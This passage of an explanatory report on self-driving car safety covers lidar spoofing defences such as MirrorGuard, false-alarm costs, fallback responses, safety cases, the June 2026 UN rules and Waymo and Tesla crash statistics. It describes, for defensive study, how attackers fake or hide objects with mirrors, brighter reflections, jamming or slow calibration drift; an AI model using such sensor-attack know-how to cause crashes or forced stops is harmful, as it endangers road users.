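| Following car hit it from behind, mirror at 45° | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The median stop lasted only 0.88 seconds, but the simulated driver behind took 1.75 seconds to react. The repeated drives differed only in the software's start-up timing, so they amount to two situations tested many times and are weak evidence about other streets. On the real recordings, two older defences, CARLO and a check of consistency over time, missed all 191 phantoms, and a third, the shadow check, couldn't separate them from real vehicles.

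MirrorGuard doesn't address mirrors that hide real objects, and it assumes a flat board that doesn't move. The tests didn't cover rain, fog or changes in light, or include a dedicated trial with glass buildings and wet roads. A faster car also has less time to observe a phantom. At 35 km/h, MirrorGuard missed one simulated phantom in five, each time because the phantom appeared in only three scans.

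An attacker who knows the design might look for a brighter object to reflect. Doubling the phantom's brightness cut the share of its points that MirrorGuard removed to 89.3% on the recordings and 81.6% in simulation, though the simulated car still didn't stop. MirrorGuard can also remove real data, deleting up to 7.2% of a pedestrian's points when the pedestrian stood beside a phantom.

MirrorGuard also delays the roughly 5% of points that lie in suspicious directions, so they reach the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan instead of 0.13. A person walking in front of a suspected mirror would therefore show up 0.6 seconds late. In the earlier stopping-distance example, the car had only 0.92 seconds to confirm that someone was there.

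### Hardened training and proofs

A maker can instead train a model on manipulated data. Bouferroum and colleagues compared MirrorGuard with five published networks, which they trained on some of the mirror recordings and tested on others. The best network, LMNet, removed 98.4% of the phantom's points, slightly more than MirrorGuard, but only 50% when the mirror angles were outside the range in its training data. After training only on simulated mirrors, all five networks did well in new simulated drives but deleted far more real points than false ones in the recordings. These networks filter points rather than detect objects, but detectors trained on manipulated data probably have similar limits, because they learn the attacks in their training set. Some training makes matters worse, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that training with pasted cars did so in the ATLAS tests.

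A proof of robustness covers every manipulation of a defined kind, including ones nobody has tried. *PatchCleanser* (2022), by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, gives such a proof for a sticker in a photograph. The software makes copies of the image, each with a different square blanked out. Wherever the sticker is, at least one of the squares covers it completely. If the classifier gives the right answer on the clean image with any two of the squares blanked, no sticker up to the assumed size can change the final result. With 36 square positions, checking one image requires classifying 666 blanked copies.

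On a standard set of photographs, the method classified 83.9% of clean images correctly. For 62.1% of the clean images, it could prove its answer safe against one square sticker covering 2% of the image. The proof doesn't cover a sticker over a tenth of a stop sign, or coloured light across the whole sign. It also applies only to the label of a single image, so a manufacturer would still have to work out whether the car stops.

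*Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that compares its lidar scan with those of neighbouring cars, estimates where the real obstacles are, and follows a control rule proven to avoid those places. The method assumes that attackers can usually manipulate only one car's lidar at a time. The guarantee gives little protection if the estimates are wrong, which could happen if a neighbour sends false data, and it isn't available when no other cars are nearby.

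### What false alarms cost

A detector that runs on every scan can raise many false alarms even if its error rate per scan is low. At 10 scans a second, a car makes 36,000 scans an hour. One false alarm per 100,000 scans is then 0.36 false alarms an hour for each car, or about 10,800 a day for a fleet of 3,000 cars driving ten hours each.

Suppose the cars brake hard at every alarm and 1 in 1,000 of those stops, an invented figure, ends with a car hitting them from behind. The fleet would have about 11 such crashes a day, or 24 per million miles if each car covers 150 miles a day. That is eight times the human rate of 3 used earlier. To keep these crashes to a tenth of the human rate, the detector could raise at most one false alarm in 8 million scans.

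Nobody has shown a false-alarm rate close to that low for MirrorGuard. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one in 8 million would take 24 million scans without a false alarm, or 667 hours of driving. The attack-free recordings contain 4,844 simulated scans and 459 real ones, less than nine minutes in total. MirrorGuard removed nothing from the simulated scans and nothing on the car's path in the real ones, which is encouraging. But even if the scans were independent, 5,303 of them would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,800, or 20 false alarms an hour.

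Almost every alarm will be false. If the fleet raises 10,800 alarms a day and someone attacks one car each day, fewer than 1 alarm in 10,000 is genuine. Requiring an alarm in four consecutive scans reduces false alarms from random noise, but not from a shop window that triggers one in every scan. Reacting only to objects in the car's path is more reliable. If those objects cause 1 alarm in 50, the daily total falls to 216.

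Needless braking already injures people even when no one attacks the vehicle. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes workplace-safety records for 2024 and 2025. The firm that employs Waymo's test drivers reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from hard braking. A driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked hard for no known reason. Zoox drivers described abrupt braking, sometimes for road debris that did not exist.

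Crash reports suggest that braking for things that aren't there is a smaller problem on the road, at least for Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, half of the time while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Only a couple may have followed this kind of braking. A defence that added thousands of hard stops a day would quickly worsen that record.

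### Faults, attacks and unfamiliar scenes

A car also needs monitors for problems unrelated to manipulation. Some monitor the sensors, for example by checking timestamps, the number of lidar points in each direction and the contrast of camera images. Others detect scenes unlike the training data, often by measuring how far a network's internal values are from those it produced in training. A third kind compares the weather, road and speed with the limits of the ODD. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) explains that monitoring the ODD lets a car reduce its capabilities as it approaches a limit, before its driving becomes unsafe.

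Monitors for unfamiliar scenes have the weakest evidence. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of fallback planning, found that methods for physical hazards typically come with formal guarantees, whereas methods for unfamiliar scenes rely heavily on tests. Monitors for unfamiliar scenes are also prone to false alarms. A monitor that flags 1% of ordinary camera frames raises 360 alarms an hour at ten frames a second, and an unusual lorry may set off an alarm without being dangerous.

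The car often can't tell a fault from an attack. If part of the lidar scan goes blank, the cause may be mud, a broken laser or jamming. A gap that stays 30 degrees to the left of the bonnet for an hour is probably mud, while one that swings round as the car passes a parked van probably has an outside cause. The car usually has to act before it can collect that evidence, so its response should depend on what it can still perceive. Engineers can work out the cause later from the recorded data, and they need to do so because a jammer, unlike mud, affects every car that passes.

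A monitor also needs a fixed reference. The slow calibration attack described earlier shifts the calibration by 0.05 degrees a week. A monitor that compares each week with the last would accept every step, but one that compares today's calibration with the factory value could raise an alarm at 0.2 degrees, after four weeks, well before the camera's and lidar's boxes stop matching.

### Choosing the response

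A car that detects possibly unreliable sensor data can ignore the sensor, slow down, hand control to a person or stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* points out that the abilities a car needs after a fault depend on whether it must keep driving or only come to a stop.

Ignoring a sensor works when another one covers the same area and doesn't share the problem. However, an attacker who wants to hide something would also like the car to ignore the sensor. A sensible rule is to let a doubtful sensor add obstacles but not remove them, unless a different kind of sensor positively shows empty road. The car can also ignore the sensor in only one direction, as MirrorGuard does, instead of switching it off.

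Slowing down early gives a car time to check whether a detected object is real. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second detects a doubtful object 70 metres ahead, it can take half a second to react, brake at only 2 metres per second squared, and still stop 6 metres short. It can therefore keep checking as it slows, and speed up again if the object proves false. The driver behind has plenty of time to respond. If the object first appears 25 metres ahead, the car has to brake at once, despite the risk of being hit from behind, because it needs about 26 metres to stop even with hard braking.

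In the first approach, which Zheng and colleagues call proactive, the planner follows a path that suits both possibilities for as long as it can, and chooses between them only when it has more information. Reactive methods switch to a fallback after the car has detected the problem. This works better for a dead sensor than for an uncertain object detection. Zheng and colleagues found that most methods for internal faults are reactive.

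A system can hand over control safely only if a person is ready to take it. In driver assistance that person is the driver, who may need more warning than the system can give, as the Tesla crashes in fog and glare suggest. A robotaxi can ask remote staff for help, but 10,800 false alarms a day, at one minute each, would take them 180 hours. *Automated vehicles* describes cases in which the remote operator must choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and moving it at unacceptable risk. An attacker can also cut the connection, so the car must be able to cope without remote help.

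Stopping can endanger other drivers, although it is the usual default because it seems safe. In October 2025 a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways mistakenly drove onto US 101 near San Francisco and stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Understanding AI reports that four vehicles got around it over the next two minutes and 18 seconds. The fifth hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.5 metres) onto the road below. The longer a car stands in a traffic lane, the more drivers have to avoid it.

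The damage grows when a whole fleet reacts to the same trigger. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, some in the middle lane of a fast ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost their connection to Baidu's servers, which triggered a rule to stop in place, and that several rear-end crashes followed. Baidu has not confirmed this explanation. If it is right, anyone able to block the connection could have caused the same jam without touching a car. The commentary adds that a Chinese national standard awaiting approval would require the driving system to handle a lost connection by itself.

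Blocked roads can also cost lives elsewhere. *When Stopping Fails* describes a robotaxi that stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026 and obstructed an ambulance. An attacker may therefore want a vehicle to stop, and forcing a stop takes much less skill than causing a crash. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* mentions research at the University of California, Irvine, which found that autonomous vehicles often make dangerous stops for harmless roadside objects.

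*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* argues that a manoeuvre shouldn't be called "minimal risk" if the vehicle performs it without analysing its surroundings. *Automated vehicles* goes further and suggests that a car shouldn't drive on a road where a fallback would leave it somewhere unacceptable. That would rule out some tunnels and bridges, but it is easier to enforce than a promise to stop safely.

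The responses below are one reasonable set for a robotaxi with lidar, cameras and radar. Speeds are the same as in the example above unless stated otherwise.

| What the car registers | Possible causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar blank on the left, cameras clear | Mud, broken laser, jamming | Slow down, avoid left turns, end the trip at the next safe place |
| Object 70 metres ahead, in lidar only | Mirror, injected points, dark clothing at night | Ease off and keep checking; stop if doubt remains |
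| Object 25 metres ahead, in lidar only | The same | Brake hard |
| Position jumps by a lane's width | False satellite signal, tunnel, old map | Follow the lane lines, slow down, pull over if the jump persists |
| All lidar lost on a motorway | Power fault, jamming | Use cameras and radar to reach the shoulder or next exit |
| Connection to remote staff lost | Network outage, power cut, jamming | Finish the trip or park, without stopping in the lane |

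Testers can check each row by producing both the fault and the attack, for example by unplugging the lidar in one run and jamming it in another. They should include a following vehicle and record where the car ends up and how long it stays there, because a car that avoids the phantom but blocks a motorway for ten minutes hasn't passed.

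## Building the safety case and getting approval

Before release, somebody has to put the test results together and decide whether they are enough. They do this in a safety case, which contains a claim about the vehicle, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. HORIBA MIRA treats the argument as compulsory, alongside evidence from analysis, testing and the maker's safety management. Without the argument, a regulator would have to guess how thousands of test reports fit together.

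### A case for one claim

Take the claim "the vehicle avoids pedestrians crossing at night in its ODD". Nobody can test it in that form, because no car avoids every pedestrian. Suppose the maker rewrites it like this: on city streets at up to 15 metres per second (54 km/h), outside fog and heavy rain, the car hits a crossing pedestrian in at most 10 of every 100,000 night encounters in which it has to slow down. It then allows 5 of the 10 for perception, 3 for prediction and planning, and 2 for faults and for driving outside the ODD. (All the figures in this case are invented.)

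| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest counter-argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception reports the person while the car can still stop | 60,000 recorded night encounters replayed through this release, with no misses | The recordings include the people who are hardest to detect | An older detector picked out the encounters, so anyone it overlooked is missing |
| The planner gives way to a person it knows about | 100,000 simulated crossings without a collision | Simulated people pause, run and turn back as real ones do | Most of the recorded behaviour comes from daytime, when fewer people are drunk |
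| The real car stops as the simulated one does | 40 night runs on a track with a moving dummy | Track, tyres and dummy resemble the street | The track was dry, and the dummy reflects more light than a dark coat |
| The car drives slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it can detect a person | Speed records from ordinary night driving | The detection distance is known | Oncoming headlights shorten it without the car registering the change |
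| Faults and bad weather lead to a safe response | Fault injection and tests of the weather monitor | The monitor doesn't share the fault it looks for | A dirty lens can blind the camera and the monitor together |

The figures of 60,000 and 100,000 come from the rule of three. The 40 track runs are too few to support a claim about the collision rate, since they rule out only rates above 7%. They are for checking the simulator's stopping distances, and the safety case should present them that way.

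When the limit is divided among the parts, the combined claim keeps the 95% confidence of the separate tests, but only if the parts cover every way of failing. If they do, a car with a true failure rate above 10 in 100,000 must have at least one part above its own limit, and that part has at most a 5% chance of passing its test.

The counter-argument about the recordings is the most serious. To answer it, the maker could have people search randomly chosen stretches of night driving for pedestrians, using lidar and a thermal camera. Suppose they find 2,000, and 10 of them are missing from the test set. That is 0.5% of encounters, but if the new detector misses 1 in 50 such pedestrians, they add 10 misses per 100,000 encounters, twice the perception limit.

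### Where tampering enters

The limit of 10 in 100,000 can't cover tampering, because nobody knows how often an attacker will try. Tampering needs its own sub-claim about what happens when someone does try, for example that hiding a pedestrian from the lidar doesn't lead to a collision. The evidence is a set of runs with and without the manipulation. Daytime runs aren't enough, because a camera that prevents a collision by day when lidar points are removed may not do so at night, when it performs worst.

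Security evidence also supports the other rows of the table. Signed software shows that the release in the car is the one the maker tested, and provenance records show that nobody altered the 60,000 recordings. If either check fails, the perception result provides little evidence about the car on the street, even if no attacker has touched a sensor. A cybersecurity certificate under Regulation 155 helps, but it covers the maker's processes and would not be enough to establish the night-time claim.

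### What an assessor looks for

UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product has to cover. It lists topics such as machine learning, sensor failure, maintenance and interaction with people, and gives examples of hazards and bad arguments. It doesn't set a pass mark or require particular sensors or test mileage. A maker can leave out many of the items if it explains why they don't apply. An independent assessor then reviews the case. Conforming to UL 4600 means that the maker has dealt with the topics properly, but it doesn't prove that the car is safe.

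An assessor can find gaps by going through the hazard list and looking for the claim that deals with each hazard. The claim above covers people who cross the road, but not someone lying in the lane or someone thrown into it by another car, as happened in San Francisco.

Evidence becomes outdated when the software, the hardware or the ODD changes. Suppose track tests showed that the car detects a dark-clothed dummy 20 metres away, and the maker later raised the top speed from 40 to 54 km/h. With the braking assumed earlier, the car needs 16 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 26 metres from 54 km/h. The test result is still accurate, but it no longer shows that the car can stop in time. Each item of evidence should therefore be labelled with the software version, sensor set and conditions it applies to.

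A safety argument written to fit a decision already made is harder to spot because every page may be accurate. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) investigated the loss of a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before the fire, left more than 40% of the listed hazards open. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

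An assessor can check for this by comparing dates. Suppose the replay of night encounters produced two misses, and the engineers then decided that neither pedestrian had really been "crossing". With two misses, the 95% upper limit is 10.5 in 100,000, double the allowance, so the result depends on that decision. The assessor should ask who made it, whether they also re-examined the encounters the car passed, and which result would have stopped the release. If nobody can name such a result, the tests did not influence the release decision.

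### How companies decide

Waymo's twelve release criteria also include collision-avoidance tests, interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, and traffic-rule compliance. Favarò and colleagues treat the release decision as an estimate of the risk that remains in one release candidate, the software version proposed for the road. An earlier Waymo paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), explains that reviewers examine the results of all the methods and then apply safety and engineering judgement to the particular case, so no formula turns the results into a yes or no. The update that led cars to pass stopped school buses presumably went through some version of this review.

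Aurora, which began running driverless lorries in Texas in 2025, organises its published safety case under five claims: that the lorry drives proficiently, fails safely, keeps improving, withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and comes from a trustworthy company. It reported progress towards launch as the share of the work on the case that it had completed. That figure can be misleading, because a case with 380 of 400 claims closed is 95% complete even if the 20 left include the one about pedestrians at night. To its credit, Aurora postponed the launch from the end of 2024 to April 2025, although investors were waiting for it, because the validation work for the case wasn't finished.

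### The UN rules of June 2026

Both companies decide for themselves when a case is good enough. Under the rules that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted on 24 June 2026, an authority would check the case. The rules come in two versions because countries approve vehicles differently. Under UN Regulation 185, an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and other countries applying the regulation accept that approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a group of countries, including the United States and China, that don't all use this system. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country then decides how much of the regulation to put into national law, and must tell the UN in writing if it can't adopt it.

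UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists manufacturers' main duties. They need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system. They must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, prove that their test environments, including simulators, are credible, and monitor and report on the cars in use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the January draft, adds that the compulsory data recorder must resist manipulation and that the manufacturer must supply what others need to interpret the recorded data.

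According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, the draft also required a car to stay in place after a collision until a road safety agent directs it to move. Cruise's robotaxi would have broken that rule. The Alliance objects that in many places an agent might not arrive for some time.

The rules require the system to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", but they give no crash rate and no list of tests with pass marks. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, Japan's representative explains that the drafters chose to rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

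That choice makes sense because one set of rules has to cover a valet-parking feature at 30 km/h and a robotaxi in city traffic, and no single crash rate or test suits both. If the rules set a fixed list of tests, manufacturers would tune their software to it. Proving that a car meets a numerical crash target would also take the enormous mileages calculated earlier, which no new manufacturer has. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who worked on the rules, praises them for being neutral between technologies and for allowing for lessons from cars already on the road.

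The objection is that approval then depends on the judgement of whoever reads the case. The Alliance complains that the driver standard defines no baseline and no way to show equivalence, and that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many scenarios are enough. It also doubts that any country has the skills to assess safety cases in the depth required. The Alliance has an interest in lighter regulation, and the test it would prefer, absence of unreasonable risk, has no numerical threshold either, but its question about how to measure the driver standard is fair. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let each manufacturer explain how it applies the standard, without presuming that any approach is better. The choice of driver model can change whether a crash counts as avoidable, as the comparison of reference drivers showed.

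An approval authority could decide for itself what "careful and competent driver" means. The British consultation *Automated vehicles* reports that the Dutch authority, considering how to assess automated lane keeping, defines one as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. But a manufacturer can apply in a country with a lower standard than the Dutch one, and the other countries will have to accept the approval. When Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also applied to countries receiving approvals, the British representative answered that they applied only to the country granting them.

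UN News expected Regulation 185 to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027, and it fails if more than a fifth of the parties object. The guidance for assessors won't be considered for adoption until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the first assessors may have to start with a draft.

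As a workable compromise, authorities could require each manufacturer to write down its own numbers, such as the 10 in 100,000 above, before testing begins, and then compare them across manufacturers. This would keep the flexibility and give assessors something definite to check. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) goes partway towards this. If the driving system helps cause a crash during approval testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause and show that the final version addresses it.

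### Four national routes

| Place | Decision before release | Standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | An authority approves the vehicle type | No more overall risk than a comparable manually driven vehicle | In force for three uses, mostly in small numbers |
| United Kingdom | Type approval, then authorisation as self-driving | Careful and competent human driver | Act passed in 2024; safety principles and authorisation process unfinished |
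| China | National admission of vehicles and local permission to operate | National rule based on the UN draft, with more detail | Pilots and local permits |
| United States | None at federal level for a car that meets the existing standards; some states require permits | Vehicle standards that don't test driving ability | Federal framework still before Congress |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU rules for vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. National governments still control where the vehicles may operate, so approval alone doesn't allow them onto a city's streets. A remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre while the car is standing still but may not drive the car, which excludes the remote steering involved in Tesla's crashes in Austin.

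The regulation defines unreasonable risk by the overall level for occupants and other road users, so Car A in the earlier table of death rates could meet that standard. Its technical annex gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indication of what might be acceptable. At 25 mph, a maker would need 750 million miles without a death to show a rate that low with 95% confidence. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that the draft's tests dealt mainly with other vehicles and too little with pedestrians and cyclists, so a maker shouldn't count on official tests to support the night-time claim.

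The EU limits registrations to 1,500 a year for each vehicle type, according to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the Commission lifted this limit for valet parking in March 2026. Under the limit, a robotaxi fleet the size of Waymo's would take three years to register if all its vehicles were of one type.

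In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation step after type approval, in which the government decides whether the car can drive safely and legally by itself. The consultation proposes ten principles for that decision. One requires any human data used for comparison to represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so a comparison with drivers in Phoenix would need adjusting. The principles leave out cyber resilience, which the government intends to cover in other rules. An assessor who looked only at the principles could therefore approve the pedestrian case without its tampering row. For pilot schemes, the authorities have adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess human drivers.

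China's representative told the UN working group in January that the national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. Until such rules apply, companies depend on a national pilot programme that four ministries launched in 2023 and on permission from individual cities. A robotaxi's record in Wuhan therefore doesn't automatically entitle it to operate in Beijing.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal official reviews a safety case before release. A company needs a federal exemption only if the car departs from existing standards, for example by having no brake pedal, and exemptions cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) concerns exemptions for commercial services. The agency has also proposed changing the brake standard to suit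 cars without pedals and has withdrawn AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into US law.

Federal regulators mostly act once the cars are on the road, when they can investigate, demand documents and seek a recall. In July 2026, for example, NHTSA sent developers a letter warning them about vehicles obstructing emergency crews (Holland & Knight, 2026). States can be stricter, as California was with Cruise.

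## Judging the fleet after release

Once the cars carry passengers, the operator and outsiders can count real crashes instead of relying on predicted rates. Over enough miles, the count is good evidence of how often the cars crash compared with human drivers, but it does little to show whether they keep making the same mistake in one situation, as Waymo's cars did with stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes.

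### Making the two crash rates comparable

A fleet's crash rate and the human rate it is compared with must count the same thing. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. An operator counts how many of its own cars crash, so its rate should be compared with the human rate for crashed vehicles. Waymo gives the US figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Compared with the first figure, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would seem to crash over 70% more often than they do.

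A fair comparison also has to account for where the cars drive. In an invented example, people have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles in the centre, so they average 2.8. For a robotaxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles in the centre, the benchmark should be 4.8. If the fleet has 3 injury crashes per million miles, its rate is slightly above the human average but 38% below the adjusted benchmark. Waymo makes this adjustment with police and mileage data from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't use them to adjust for time of day, although people crash more often late at night.

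Police records also omit many crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises its human benchmark to allow for this. The benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, but would be about 2.56 without the correction. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would then still be 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82% lower.

Driverless fleets and human drivers should be compared on an outcome that both record in much the same way. Minor bumps are unsuitable because few people would call the police about them, yet in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Injuries are better, but counting them favours cars that travel empty between passengers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined 167 driverless crashes from several operators and found that 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes involving human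 drivers. The share was 44% among driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer for crash rates, but Jang's figures describe how harmful a crash is once it has happened.

### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

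With only three crashes, the estimate is uncertain. If the cars' true average over that distance were 8.8 such crashes, they would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.62, they would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.62 to 8.8 crashes, or 85% to 99% fewer than human drivers would have. The other intervals below come from Waymo's counts in the same way, treating the human figure as exact.

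| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

Evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes there. Cars no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

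The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. Jang's data help explain the smaller reduction. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while human drivers do both equally often. If that ratio holds for Waymo's 88 rear-end injury crashes, other drivers hit its cars in about 78 of them, compared with about 85 for average drivers over the same distance. On this rough estimate, most of the reduction comes from Waymo's cars running into others less often.

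### Independent checks

Waymo's staff developed this method, so outside checks are valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, describes one in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes on public roads, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. Of those that did, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

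TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers. With 64 crashes, the 95% interval for the 68% reduction is roughly 60% to 76%. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though based on few miles.

The result depends on what counts as a crash that people would report. Jang had a language model apply a written rule to comparable crashes, and it classed 27% as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its rate would be about 61% below the human rate instead of 68%. The reports are also incomplete. In 20 of 112 crashes where the form recorded an airbag deployment, the model classed the crash as unreportable because the operator's written account didn't mention the airbag.

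Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison in which Waymo vehicles, over 25.3 million miles, had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers generally. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re led the comparison with Waymo, and IIHS relied on Waymo for its mileage, so neither check is fully independent.

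### What the miles leave open

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough to compare them. At the 2013 US rate used earlier, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. *Data* (2026), a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, mentions one death in the federal reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit the motorcyclist and drove off. A fleet with the same death rate as the average driver would have one death or none in 271 million miles about one time in five.

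The comparison also leaves out freeways, so it can't show whether Waymo is safer there, and it pools every software release since the service began. The fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in spring 2026, enough for roughly 11 injury crashes at its usual rate. If an update doubled the rate, the operator would probably notice within a month or two. If an update raised it by 20%, the monthly count would go from 11 to about 14, an increase that often happens by chance.

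### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, cites the company's claim that its FSD software has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Even if the count is right, it can't be compared with Waymo's, because each FSD mile has a human driver ready to intervene. If drivers catch nine in ten of the errors that would cause a crash, the software alone would crash ten times as often, which would more than cancel the claimed advantage.

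Drivers also choose where to use FSD. Non-highway driving made up 36% of its miles in Tesla's November 2025 report and 42% in its October 2026 report. As an invented example, suppose people have 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 elsewhere, and do 70% of their driving elsewhere, for an average of 1.55. A system exactly as safe as people on each kind of road, but with only 36% of its miles off the highway, would average 1.04 and appear a third safer. Drivers may also turn the system off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, which removes the hardest miles from its record.

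Motorhead reports that crashes with airbag deployments in Teslas using driver assistance rose 186% on ordinary roads and 160% on highways in the first nine months of 2026. People also used the system for more miles, so these counts can't support the newsletter's headline without a crash rate for human drivers in comparable conditions.

Tesla's robotaxis are a fairer comparison with Waymo's, but their record is short. Those without a safety monitor had 24 reported crashes in nearly 2 million miles, and many of the crashes may have been minor. If 22% were serious enough for a person to report, as in the IIHS sample, there were about five such crashes, or 2.6 per million miles. With only five crashes, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.8 per million miles, so the robotaxis could be much safer than human drivers or somewhat worse.

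### What the crash reports contain

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Companies don't have to report mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. A 2025 amendment also raised the damage threshold for reporting, so a drop in reports that year doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

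Operators fill in the crash report forms differently. When nobody is at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that 455 of the 456 crashes marked "None" between 2021 and 2024 were Waymo's. Towing is also a misleading sign of how severe a crash was. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159, largely because operators collect cars that can't resume driving even when the damage is slight.

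Remote driving is also hard to find in the forms, as the Austin crashes showed. Motorhead now counts five Tesla robotaxi crashes under remote control, and in two of them only the narrative mentions the remote operator.

The larger gap is that crash reports omit dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. If a car drives past children getting off a school bus and hits nobody, somebody has to find the incident in the fleet's own recordings or hear about it from outside.

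### Stopped school buses

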